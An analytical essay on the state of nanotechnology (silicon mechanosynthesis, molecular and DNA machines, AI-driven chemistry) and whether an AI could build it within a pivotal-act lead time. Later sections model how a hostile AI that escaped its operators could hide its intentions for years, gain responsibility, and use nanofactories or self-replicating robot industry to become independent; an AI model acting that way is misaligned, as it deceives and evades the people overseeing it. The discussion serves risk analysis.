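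Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a probe, because experimenters were still mostly sliding atoms across surfaces. Reliably picking up an atom and dropping it was much harder. An ordinary tip adds to the difficulty because the experimenter rarely knows which atoms are at its end or how they are arranged.

### Placing carbon on silicon

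CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, avoids this problem by swapping the usual roles of the microscope's probe and the surface. Its probe ends in a flat, clean silicon crystal, and tall molecules stand on the surface opposite. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the end of the probe. The molecules also serve as tools that can react with the probe, so the structure grows there. Chemists make these tools in bulk and know the structure of each one. After using one, the operator moves the probe over a fresh one, which can image the result and carry out the next step.

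The project continues the diamond group's work, with money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the experiments to the pair's two decades of theoretical work on tools, carbon placement and ways a reaction can fail.

The main tool is a small cage of atoms with three legs that bond to the surface. At the top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms, capped with iodine to keep them from reacting too early. The operator removes the iodine with a voltage and lines the tool up with its target, then sets the voltage to zero and brings the two surfaces together. Each attempt goes 50 picometres deeper, about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Between attempts, the operator takes a microscope image to check for changes.

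Barrera and colleagues first used the tool to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 kelvin. The reaction is easy because hydrogen bonds about 2 eV more strongly to the tool's carbon than to silicon. When the surfaces are far apart, a barrier of about 1.2 eV keeps the hydrogen where it is. Pushing them together removes the barrier, so the hydrogen moves even with almost no heat.

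Depositing carbon on a surface is harder. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) started with hydrogen-covered silicon and removed the hydrogen from two neighbouring silicon atoms. The outer atom of the tool's carbon pair bonds to one of them. As the tool withdraws, the pair's bond to germanium breaks, and according to the researchers' simulation, the freed end then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom. The pair ends up bridging the two silicon atoms.

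Repeating this, they placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, which made a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. The most complex sequence made two such chains side by side, in four steps:

- The first pair bonded correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%.
- A second pair went down beside it in 71 of 73, or 97%.
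- Extending one of the pairs to four atoms worked in 45 of 49, or 92%.
- Extending the other worked in 27 of 32, or 84%.

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without an error. Once made, the pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. In 2023, titotal wrote that depositing one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, which is still a fair account of the work on diamond but no longer of the work on silicon.

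Most of this reliability comes from preparing the surface. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. When the carbon did stay, it could settle in several positions. The researchers could rarely aim for a particular arrangement over more than about five steps. At a 54% success rate per step, all five would succeed about one time in twenty.

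They did much better at removing silicon on purpose. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool took a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. In some cases a single contact also knocked a second silicon atom loose, so the perfect success counts don't mean that the surface always ended up exactly as planned. They showed that another tool could pick up the loose atom.

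These experiments also tested how far calculations can be trusted. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 eV for the germanium–carbon bond, which has to break, and 5.139 eV for the silicon–carbon bond, which has to hold. The tool should therefore have been slightly more likely to take its carbon back, but it left the carbon behind more than nine times in ten. This makes the 2006 diamond simulation, which titotal found hard to believe, a little more plausible. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because the energies in the simulation favoured the wrong result by about 2 eV, and the diamond tool holds its carbon with two bonds instead of one.

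All these results come from one company, which has filed patents on the method and treats the data as its property, though it will consider requests from academics. The company is also working on other tools. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Somewhereville, 2025), by one of the company's researchers, introduces a molecule that presents a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, nearly the smallest unit that could be useful for building with carbon.

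### Machines in solution

Chemists can also make molecules that move other molecules in a liquid. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three pioneers of such machines. David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester has come closest to using them for manufacturing. In 2013 it reported a molecular ring that slides along a track, picks up amino acids in the order it meets them and joins them into a short chain. About 10^18 of these machines worked at once and produced milligrams of product. Each took hours to form a bond, whereas a ribosome forms many in a second. Each machine could run only once, because it removed the amino acids from its track as it moved.

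Leigh's group later built a molecular arm that carries a cargo between two sites about two nanometres apart, controlled partly by changes in the acidity of the solution. Between 79% and 85% of the cargo molecules reached the chosen site. In 2017 the group used a related arm to hold a molecule near one or the other of two catalytic sites while it reacted. By choosing the position for each step, the chemists could make any one of four products that contain the same atoms in different spatial arrangements. Smalley had doubted that chemistry could be programmed by controlling position, and this system does so, but only for those four products.

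DNA is easier to program, because strands with matching sequences bind to each other. In 2010, Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built a small assembly line in which a DNA walker passed three stations. Each station could either add a gold particle or not, so the line could make eight different products. Researchers in Munich later built a DNA arm, 25 nanometres long, that an electric field can move to a new position within milliseconds. Others have used a folded DNA device to attack tumours in mice. These machines handle parts several nanometres across or larger, and they do not control where each atom goes.

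Some DNA structures also copy themselves. In 2017 the New York group, with the physicist Paul Chaikin, described flat DNA rafts that line up on a matching template. Ultraviolet light joins the new rafts, and warmth then releases the copy, which serves as a template in the next cycle. After 24 cycles there were more than 7 million copies. Perfect doubling would have given nearly 17 million, so each cycle multiplied the number by about 1.93. In 2023 the group described a DNA robot about 100 nanometres in size that grips parts, folds them into position for joining and can make copies of itself. In both cases the experimenters supplied ready-made DNA parts, which the structures could arrange but could not make from simple chemicals.

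Proteins can do more chemistry than DNA, and AI has made them much easier to design. David Baker's group at the University of Washington has designed protein rings that fit around protein axles. Surrounding molecules jostle the rings at random, which makes them turn, but no fuel drives them in one direction. In 2025 the group reported enzymes, designed from scratch with AI, that split ester bonds. The enzymes' measured structures matched the designs to within a tenth of a nanometre. An enzyme of this kind performs one reaction on one kind of molecule. Nobody has yet combined designed proteins into a machine that follows a changeable program to build other machines.

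### How far each route is from a nanofactory

A nanofactory would have to make a wide range of objects, including its own parts, though not every possible object. CBN's microscope can be aimed at any target and could in principle use many kinds of tool. So far it adds only pairs of carbon atoms, and removes hydrogen and silicon. Its X contains 18 carbon atoms, while Drexler allowed a billion atoms for an assembler. Leigh's arm can make any of four products, and the DNA assembly line any of eight. The most versatile builder available today is the natural ribosome, which can make almost any protein from a suitable gene but cannot make anything else.

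CBN's error rates are good for such a young technique but far too high for a factory. At 93% per placement, 200 placements in a row would succeed about once in a million attempts if mistakes couldn't be repaired. An operator who could detect and undo every error would need only about 7% more attempts than if every placement succeeded. The microscope already detects most changes, but little repair has been demonstrated beyond picking up loose silicon atoms.

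A perfect score in a hundred trials also doesn't show that errors are rare enough, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show by counting alone that fewer than one operation in a billion fails, experimenters would need about three billion trials without a failure.

Errors would be more common at higher temperatures. If the wrong reaction has to cross a barrier 0.1 eV higher than the right one, then by the formula in the previous section it would happen about once in 3.5 million operations at 77 kelvin, but about once in 50 at room temperature. At 4 kelvin, heat causes almost no errors of this kind, so the failures that Cowie and colleagues saw must have other causes. The team suggests that the tool may bend sideways, the operator may not aim well enough, or hydrogen may jump to the tool by a quantum effect.

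The probe is also slow. One placement a minute would be fast for a procedure that takes a new image after every small approach. At that rate, placing a billion carbon atoms two at a time would take about 950 years, while Drexler's assembler would copy itself in seventeen minutes. A million probes, each making a different part, would cut this to about eight hours, but someone would then have to fit the parts together, which was the second stage of the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan. Nobody has built such an array for placing carbon.

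Molecular machines in solution can work in very large numbers. Even if each of Leigh's 10^18 machines had taken a whole day to form one bond, together they would have formed more than ten trillion bonds a second. They could do this because they all made the same product. A factory that makes many different parts must give its machines different instructions, which is much harder when the machines are floating in a flask.

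Only the DNA structures have copied themselves, and they used parts that people had made. CBN's microscope cannot make its own tools or another microscope. The closest thing to a designed machine that makes its own parts is a bacterium with a synthetic genome, which researchers had cut to 473 genes by 2016. It divides about every three hours, but the researchers had to put the genome into an existing cell to start it, and they did not know the function of about a third of the genes.

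## Whether an AI could skip most of the laboratory work

Current laboratory work is so far from producing a nanofactory that the single-task plan needs an AI that can do most of the remaining development by calculation. In the list of dangers that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky describes a staged route in which designed proteins form a first, crude tool, which then builds better tools from stronger materials. Drexler proposed much the same route in 1981, but Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to complete it in very few attempts. Several of his critics accept that an AI might eventually design such machines, but they think it would have to learn from experiments at each stage, as people do.

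### What the AI would have to compute

No unknown physics stands in the way. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave around atomic nuclei, so in principle it determines which bonds form and which break. The difficulty is solving it. Electrons repel one another, and an exact solution has to cover every combination of their positions. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. Suppose a crude calculation allows each electron only ten points along each of three directions, or 1,000 possible positions. Together the electrons then have

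1,000^28 = 10^84

combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations, most commonly density functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one. The computation required grows roughly as N^3, where N is the size of the system, so doubling the size takes about eight times as much computation. DFT also needs a formula for a small but important part of the electrons' energy, and nobody knows the exact one. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, point out that users have to choose among hundreds of approximate formulas, often by checking which agrees best with experiments on similar substances. Users can't make that check for a structure unlike any that experimenters have measured.

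Coupled-cluster theory is more accurate because it accounts for how small groups of electrons move together. Its standard version, CCSD(T), is the "gold standard" of quantum chemistry. According to *Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026), the cost of CCSD(T) grows as N^7, which limits its routine use to small molecules. To see the difference, suppose that each method takes one minute for ten atoms. For 200 atoms, the size of the diamond surface in the 2006 simulation, the times would be

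DFT: 20^3 = 8,000 minutes, or about five and a half days;

CCSD(T): 20^7 = 1.28 billion minutes, or about 2,400 years.

Faster computers do little to close this gap. With a machine a thousand times faster, a chemist could use DFT on a system ten times as large, but CCSD(T) on one only 2.7 times as large.

Better methods help more. Chemists have developed versions of coupled cluster that neglect most of the interplay between distant electrons, and the computation they need grows much more slowly with the size of the molecule. A mechanosynthetic reaction directly involves only a few dozen atoms, so a program can model those accurately and the rest approximately. Cowie and colleagues did this for their carbon tool, using DFT near the reaction and a faster method further away. *Benchmarking Simulacra AI's Quantum Accurate Synthetic Data Generation for Chemical Sciences* (2025) explains that even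 CCSD(T) is dependable mainly for molecules close to their resting shape. This is a harder problem, because mechanosynthesis works by stretching bonds until they break.

### How accurate the calculations are

Chemists generally want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 0.043 eV per bond, before they trust a prediction about making or breaking bonds. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the formula that DFT lacks, using about 400,000 energy differences that they had computed with more accurate methods. Skala's average error on a standard collection of test problems is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, or 0.12 eV. This is lower than the error of the leading "hybrid" formulas, which require more computation.

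If a calculation gets the difference between two reaction barriers wrong by 0.12 eV, its predicted error rate at room temperature is wrong by a factor of about 100. An error of 0.3 eV makes it wrong by a factor of about 100,000. These errors will probably shrink, since Skala's accuracy improved steadily as the team added training data. But a network can fail on compounds unlike those in its training data. When another group tried an earlier Google DeepMind network on compounds of metals such as iron, about 30% of the calculations failed to converge.

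DFT is also too slow for anything as large as a machine. Researchers instead use machine-learned force models, trained on many DFT results to predict the forces between atoms from their positions alone. Pedretti and Righi (2026), in *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces*, trained one on 30,423 arrangements of atoms, including bare and coated diamond, silicon nitride, silica and common gases. Its energies differ from DFT's by 0.0027 eV per atom on average. For water, hydrogen and oxygen molecules splitting on diamond, it reproduces nearly all the reaction barriers to within a few tenths of an electronvolt.

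This is a large step forward for the study of diamond parts. Earlier simulations using DFT directly could follow a few hundred atoms for tens of picoseconds. Pedretti and Righi followed about 7,000 atoms through seven nanoseconds of steady sliding, on four kinds of diamond surface and under several loads. Jones complained in 2005 that nobody had done enough of this work, and an AI could now do much of it with little computation.

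A whole machine still cannot be simulated at this level of detail. The faster version of the model can handle a million atoms, and on 80 specialised processors it runs a million time steps a day. Drexler's arm would need one microsecond to place a single atom. If each step covers one femtosecond, a typical choice, simulating that microsecond would take a billion steps, or nearly three years. Engineers could skip simulating most of that cycle, because an arm moving through empty space involves no chemistry, but they would have to know which moments were safe to skip.

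Some force models cover most of the chemical elements, so an AI could apply them to a new material at once, but their record is mixed. *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential* (2026) cites earlier findings that three well-known models consistently underestimated energies and forces at surfaces, at defects and along paths over reaction barriers, the situations that matter most here. Newer models, trained on hundreds of millions of structures, do better. *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT* (2025) reports unexpectedly high accuracy for defects in metals and alloys.

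A force model's training data seems to matter more than the design of its network. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports hints of this in tests on unfamiliar problems, and notes that training sets have mostly left out surfaces because they take a lot of computation. A group with a very capable AI and many processors could fill that gap. More DFT data would not remove the errors of DFT itself, since a force model inherits them. But *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (2025) describes models that reach the more accurate CCSD(T) standard for a class of materials that includes diamond. AI will probably reduce errors in the chemistry faster than it reduces any other obstacle to skipping experiments.

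### What a calculation leaves out

A simulation starts from a specified arrangement of atoms, which may differ from the one on the laboratory surface. In the recent work on silicon, for example, the tool molecules do not all land upright, so the operator has to find a good one by looking at its image. Blue and colleagues also report that repeated heating changes the shape of the probe, and with it the electrical behaviour of the junction. An AI could learn what usually happens to such a probe, but it could not deduce the state of a particular one without measuring it.

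The experiments also produced results that nobody had predicted. Cowie and colleagues counted 351 attempts to place carbon, of which 11 gave odd products that never recurred and that the team could not explain. Another wrong product did recur, and the team needs more experiments to choose between two explanations for it. Their detailed simulation correctly predicted the main product, but reducing the error rate requires understanding the failures.

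titotal told readers in 2023 to forget the idea that advances in theory would make experiments unnecessary. Besides the limits of the equations, titotal gave a more mundane reason: much of practical engineering consists of working out what went wrong last time, and the answer may be that a colleague has been contaminating the samples. The Nottingham group lost ten months to a difficulty of that everyday sort, which no calculation about carbon bonds would have revealed.

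*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes the most direct case against skipping the laboratory. Its author accepts that people can design some complex machines that work the first time. An experienced engineer can often do this with a circuit board, because chip makers have already tested every component and know how it behaves when used as specified. No such data exist for the parts of nanomachines, so someone would first have to find out how the parts behave and affect one another, then build prototypes and study how they fail. The author expected this to require first-rate laboratories run by people, at least for several more years.

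The head of a company trying to build molecular machines supported this from experience, writing in an online discussion that calculations that need less computing power had given very precise predictions for diamond reactions that then did not work in the laboratory. The company head gave no details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. In the same discussion, an AI safety researcher imagined 10,000 of the best engineers thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and no useful experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. The company head thought they had no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

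The two disagree about whether existing measurements are enough to work out the answer. If they are, a better mind can find it. But if several theories of how a surface behaves fit all the published data, reasoning alone cannot determine which is right. Many published results also do not replicate, and an AI that could not run experiments would have trouble telling which to discard. There is plenty of published data relevant to protein machines, but so little for diamond machines that the company head's position seems much more plausible there.

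Other objections apply mainly to a hostile AI working in secret. One critic argued that such an AI, having no hands, would have to persuade people to mine, manufacture and assemble everything for it, and that they would notice long before it could do without them. The operators of a pivotal act would help their AI openly, with money, staff and as much computing power as they could buy, but they would still have to wait for equipment and results.

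### What AlphaFold shows

Yudkowsky answered *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* with the example of protein folding. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold. He thought folding was the hardest step on the route to nanotechnology, and claimed only that an AI could choose proteins that fold in an especially predictable way. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. In Yudkowsky's view, the post's reasoning would have led people to declare AlphaFold impossible.

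AlphaFold found regularities that let it predict protein structures without the exact calculation. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a problem is hopeless because the exact calculation would take too long. An AI might find other such regularities in the chemistry of diamond.

However, AlphaFold saved future laboratory work by drawing on a great deal that had already been done. Experimenters had spent decades measuring the structures of proteins and depositing them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained the system. AlphaFold also used evidence from evolution. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species gives clues to its shape.

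No comparable data exist for diamondoid machines. The nearest are from CBN's several hundred attempts on silicon, and most of those records are private. Diamond gears also did not evolve, so there are no families of related gears to compare.

Calculated data could make up for part of this. DFT and coupled cluster can give good answers for small groups of atoms, and diamond is easier to model than protein in one respect, because stiff parts don't have to fold. An AI could calculate millions of small reactions and train a model on the results, much as the Microsoft team trained Skala. The model could then predict which reactions ought to work on a perfect surface, but its training data wouldn't show how cutting, heating and handling change real ones.

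AlphaFold supports the first stage of Yudkowsky's route much better than the later ones, because that stage uses proteins, about which AI has abundant data. The next stage requires a protein tool to build something in a harder material, and nobody has measured a machine doing that.

### Designing around ignorance

Engineers do not need to predict everything, because they can choose what to build. In a passage from his later book *Radical Abundance*, which a commenter on the post quoted, Drexler writes that people built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Even now, engineers don't calculate the strength of a particular grade of steel from physical law. They measure it by pulling a sample until it breaks, then use the result in many designs. Another commenter compared this to electronics, where designers simulate a single transistor in detail and then treat it as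 a simple part with known behaviour. An AI could likewise study a few stiff components thoroughly and combine them into machines that it had never tested as a whole.

An AI could also leave wide margins for error in its calculations. A reaction needs a barrier difference of about 0.9 eV to reach the error rate in *Nanosystems*. If the calculations can be wrong by 0.3 eV, the AI can accept only reactions with a calculated difference of at least 1.2 eV. Fewer reactions would pass, but an AI could search far more candidates than people can.

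The silicon experiments offer some evidence that a larger energy margin makes a tool more reliable. Blue and colleagues calculated that the two competing bonds for their first carbon tool differed by only 0.03 eV, which they wrote made the outcome hard to predict. Their redesigned tool held its carbon pair nearly 0.3 eV more tightly and removed silicon every time, as they had hoped, although its shorter legs may also have helped.

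A designer can also prepare several alternatives. If ten designs each have an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 97%. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken belief about the surface, they will all fail. An AI that understood this would first test the beliefs its designs share, and a few such measurements might replace thousands of routine ones.

All these methods depend on some earlier experiments. Drexler's bridge builders could test samples of steel. A margin of 0.3 eV is safe only if someone has compared calculations with measurements for similar reactions and found errors below 0.3 eV. The critics are therefore right that thought alone will not produce the first machines in a new material, though their opponents are probably right that a very capable AI would need far fewer experiments than people would.

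### Thinking time and laboratory time

An AI can greatly shorten the time spent reading, designing and interpreting results. It can also shorten some of the computing, although titotal noted in 2023 that a high-quality simulation could occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. It has much less effect on the time needed to run a reaction, bring a chamber to a good vacuum or record a microscope image. If thinking takes up one week of a four-week round of work, an AI that thinks instantly still needs three weeks per round.

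Robots could remove some of the remaining delay. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to classify microscope images, repair probe tips and position single atoms. These jobs are slow and tedious, and a probe that worked day and night without an operator would gather data much faster. But titotal thinks sample preparation would remain a bottleneck, because people have to order parts, wait for deliveries and maintain the equipment.

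Automated laboratories already exist for simpler materials. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, guided by computed predictions that included some from Google DeepMind, reported making more than 40 new compounds. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of them was new. The robots had mixed and heated the ingredients quickly, but the software had misread the measurements and misidentified most of the products. The rest were already known. A more capable AI might well avoid that mistake, but it would still be limited by errors in the predictions. Luise and colleagues report that a large fraction of the molecules and materials that look promising on a computer fail when tested.

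Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed about how much laboratory work would slow a very capable AI. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of clever ideas, and was unsure whether data or computing power would hold them back. He thought people could do physical work for the AI without limiting its speed. He thought an AI with the support of a cooperative nation might build a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year, or in a couple of years at most. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. People would also have to build the automated laboratory without any help from nanotechnology, which titotal thought would probably take more than a few years.

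Kokotajlo's estimate assumes more help than most AI developers could count on, since a company planning a pivotal act would not have a nation's resources unless a government joined in. The type of machine also matters a great deal. Thousands of laboratories already make and test proteins, so an AI designing proteins could get its first results soon after finishing its first designs. For diamondoid machines, the operators would have to buy or build instruments like those CBN spent years developing before the AI could learn anything new.

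## How the date of nanotechnology changes the argument

Most research projects can survive a delay of a few years, but a pivotal act has a deadline. The group carrying it out must have the technology working before its rivals have an equally capable AI, so the plan has to meet the condition

build time < lead time.

Both intervals begin when the first group has an AI good enough for the task. In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky put the lead at three months to two years in the best case.

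### How much of the lead is left for building

The group can spend only part of its lead building nanotechnology. MIRI's 2017 outline has the leading project use much of its lead to make the AI safe, and the finished machines also need time to carry out the act. If a group with a two-year lead spent a year on safety work and needed three months for the act, it would have nine months to build nanotechnology. It could save some time by equipping laboratories and hiring staff before the AI was ready, but only for experiments it could foresee.

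Some forecasters now expect a lead near the bottom of Yudkowsky's range. *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that whoever wins the race will not have "much of a lead". In the scenario, the winner controls the world's only superintelligences for "some months". Theft could shorten the lead further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that if a US company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A rival that stole the model would have the same AI at once, however far behind its own research was.

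The first developer to build an AGI also may not be the first to build one that can carry out a pivotal act. Bensinger thought that the weakest AIs able to do real science could not carry one out, and that developers would need up to a few years to build AIs that could. Rivals would be improving their own AIs during that time.

### MIRI's estimates from 2017

In 2017 Bensinger and another MIRI researcher drafted an unpublished assessment of how hard par-biology nanotechnology would be, and Bensinger quoted from it in 2023. They saw three obstacles: working out how the pieces fit together, doing some difficult computations to find out how to build materials, and making basic tools for making better ones. Progress on each probably depended on progress on the others. They expected the world's best scientists to overcome all three with at most ten times the computing power that Google used for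 research in 2016.

They imagined fifty copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, in five teams with plenty of technicians, to judge how hard the problem would be for people of the highest ability. They also considered a more realistic project, led by someone who could attract top researchers. In both cases they assumed that AI would not improve, and they defined success as nanotechnology advanced enough to have given one group a decisive advantage over everyone else in 2017.

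| Project | Time allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty von Neumanns | 25 years | 50% |
| $10 billion | 10 years | 15% |
| $10 billion | 25 years | 40% |
| $20 billion | 50 years | 85% |

These were intuitive guesses, not the output of a formal model. The two researchers said that more time or money would hardly raise the last figure, because most of their remaining doubt was about their own reasoning and the experts who thought the technology was much harder. On these estimates, no human project could realistically meet the deadline. Even ten years, five times Yudkowsky's longest lead, gave only a 15% chance of success, so the plan relies on an AI to do decades of work in months.

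The draft also said its authors would be very surprised to learn that the job required more than 500 years of work by a group of ten von Neumanns. Five such groups working for 25 years would put in 125 group-years, so this threshold allowed for a job four times as large. They admitted that anything harder would considerably change what they expected early AI systems to do and how much those systems would matter, so MIRI would have had to rethink more than one example.

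According to a footnote, nanotechnology would give a decisive advantage only if it came suddenly. If engineers advanced it gradually over several decades, leaks, regulation and competition would make it hard for any one group to pull far ahead. The authors believed that an AGI could make progress too fast for these obstacles to matter. A group therefore has to hurry because its rivals might catch up in either AI or nanotechnology.

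One of the three obstacles has become smaller since 2017. Programs such as AlphaFold now do many of the difficult computations for proteins, so the estimate of 25 years may be too long for protein machines. The estimate did not cover diamondoid machines, which would probably take longer.

### How far an AI could compress the work

Suppose that people would need 25 years, and that an AI cannot speed up a share f of the programme, such as slow reactions and deliveries of equipment. If the rest runs s times faster, the programme takes

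T = 25 × (f + (1 − f)/s) years.

The results for a few values, in years, are:

| Share the AI cannot speed up | Rest runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8% | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The waiting that no amount of thought can remove must total less than the group's lead. Even with an AI that makes everything else a thousand times faster, this fixed share of the programme must be below 1% for the group to finish in three months, about 2% for six months, and about 8% for two years. At 20%, the programme takes five years, and an AI that thought infinitely fast would finish only a week sooner.

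An AI that simply repeated the human programme would almost certainly fail. In the earlier example of a four-week round of experiments with three weeks of laboratory work, the fixed share is 75%, and the programme would still take nearly nineteen years. The AI would have to get by with fewer rounds. If it needs only one round for every r that people would need, then

T = 25 × (f/r + (1 − f)/s).

With f at 75% and s at 1,000, the AI could run about one in nine of the experimental rounds and finish in two years, or one in 38 and finish in six months. Running many experiments in parallel has the same effect, provided that none has to wait for another's result. Savings of this size are conceivable for proteins, because so many laboratories can test them. They are harder to achieve when each new tool is needed to make the next, and the MIRI draft named that dependence as one of the obstacles.

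The 25-year estimate is also uncertain, because MIRI's researchers gave even their imaginary teams only a 50% chance of finishing in that time. If the true figure is 50 years, the largest fixed share that fits into a given lead falls by about half, to 4% for a two-year lead and 1% for a six-month lead.

Once the first machine works, copying it would use up little of the lead, even if it copied itself much more slowly than Drexler's assembler. A machine that weighs a picogram, roughly the mass of a bacterium, reaches a tonne after about 60 doublings, since 2^60 is about 10^18. That takes 20 hours at twenty minutes per doubling, about a week at three hours, and two months at a day. A million tonnes would take only 20 more doublings, if raw materials and energy kept up. Unless a doubling takes days or longer, nearly all of the build time goes into getting the first machine to work.

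### If people build it first

If people developed nanotechnology before very capable AI existed, nobody would need an AI to invent it. A group that suddenly had the technology to itself might even end the acute risk period without AI, in which case the task would require no AI alignment.

If human engineers developed nanotechnology, progress would probably be gradual, and many governments and companies would then have it. An AI carrying out a pivotal act would have to overcome opponents with their own nanofactories, so it would need to be more capable than the AI in MIRI's plan, and therefore better aligned.

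The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. It would speed up work on nanotechnology, and so shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence and might even increase them. A researcher with about nine months of full-time work on nanotechnology strategy guessed in 2022 that one of its earliest major effects would be cheaper and more powerful computers, which could bring transformative AI sooner. Limits on GPUs would also be harder to enforce if a desktop factory could make processors. The researcher advised against speeding up nanotechnology because its overall effect was uncertain and faster progress might be hard to reverse.

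A hostile AI in such a world could break into an existing nanofactory, or place an order with one, without having to design its own. But people would have had years to learn how others misuse these factories and to build defences.

### If an AI builds it within months

MIRI's plan works as intended only if the AI can build nanotechnology within months, or at most a year or two. The first group could then finish before its rivals caught up. But the group would have very little time to correct mistakes, so the AI would have to be aligned well enough before the work began. If the AI did in six months what five teams of von Neumanns would do in 25 years, it would produce fifty days' worth of their work every day. Human reviewers could check only a small part of it unless they relied on other AIs.

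The danger from a hostile AI is also greatest here, because the same speed that makes the rescue possible would be available to others. If one group's AI can go from a first design to a working factory in months, so can an AI that has escaped its operators, and so can a rival's AI once it catches up.

The date of nanotechnology also raises the question of how capable such an AI would have to be. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process". That would just about fit into Yudkowsky's longest lead. But Cotra is describing a vast population of AIs that also develop more powerful successors, whereas Yudkowsky wanted one AI that never thinks about AI design. A group that followed his advice would not have those successors, so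 it would probably need longer than a year or two. A group that did use successors would have to align every generation, which is much harder than aligning one limited system for one job.

### If it takes an AI years

If nanotechnology takes five years to build and the group is two years ahead of its rivals, it has to stop them in some other way for at least three years. A group that can do this has already performed most of the pivotal act. Nanotechnology might still help it later, for instance by making the arrangement permanent, but something else would have kept the world safe at the critical time.

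A long project changes what alignment requires. The AI would have to behave well through years of contact with laboratory staff and suppliers, and its developers would probably replace it with newer versions along the way. But they would also have more chances to notice a problem while it was still small. This is closer to ordinary engineering than to the single dangerous attempt that Yudkowsky describes.

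A hostile AI would face the same delay in the laboratory. It would depend on people for power, chips and experiments for years, and might have to hide its intentions during that time, which gives people a chance to catch it. But the delay hurts the plan more than it hurts a hostile AI, because the operators fail if a rival catches up, while the AI may be able to wait as long as nobody discovers or replaces it. People might also give it more responsibility in the meantime.

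An AI might not need nanotechnology to become independent either. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss an industrial expansion in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves, and molecular manufacturing comes last. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Damon Binder that an economy with abundant robot labour could double a simple solar power system in weeks. Such an industry would double far more slowly than bacteria, but it would start with much more mass than a bacterium's picogram. Growing from a thousand tonnes to a billion tonnes takes about 20 doublings, or a little over a year at three weeks each.

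If robots can multiply like that, a hostile AI could replace human workers before anyone had a nanofactory. A government or company could gain great power in the same way. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Nanotechnology might then arrive too late to affect the outcome.

### If nobody ever builds it

If nanotechnology is impossible or never becomes practical, the operators need another task, and the alignment they need depends on what that task requires the AI to think about. A hostile AI would lose its fastest way to do without people but would still have slower ones. Diamondoid machines are much more likely than par-biology ones to be impossible or never become practical.

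The operators would have trouble telling whether nanotechnology would never work or just hadn't worked yet, because in both cases they would see disappointing experiments while their lead ran out. A careful group would set a date for giving up and have a second task ready. But the AI would need to know enough for that task too, which could mean knowing about biology, computer security or something else that Yudkowsky's restriction was meant to keep out. Preparing for failure would therefore give up some of the safety that made nanotechnology attractive.

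### What a negotiated slowdown would change

Slowing down AI does not necessarily lengthen a developer's lead. The lead stays the same if all developers wait equally long, and shrinks if only the leader waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that US developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it lasted throughout.

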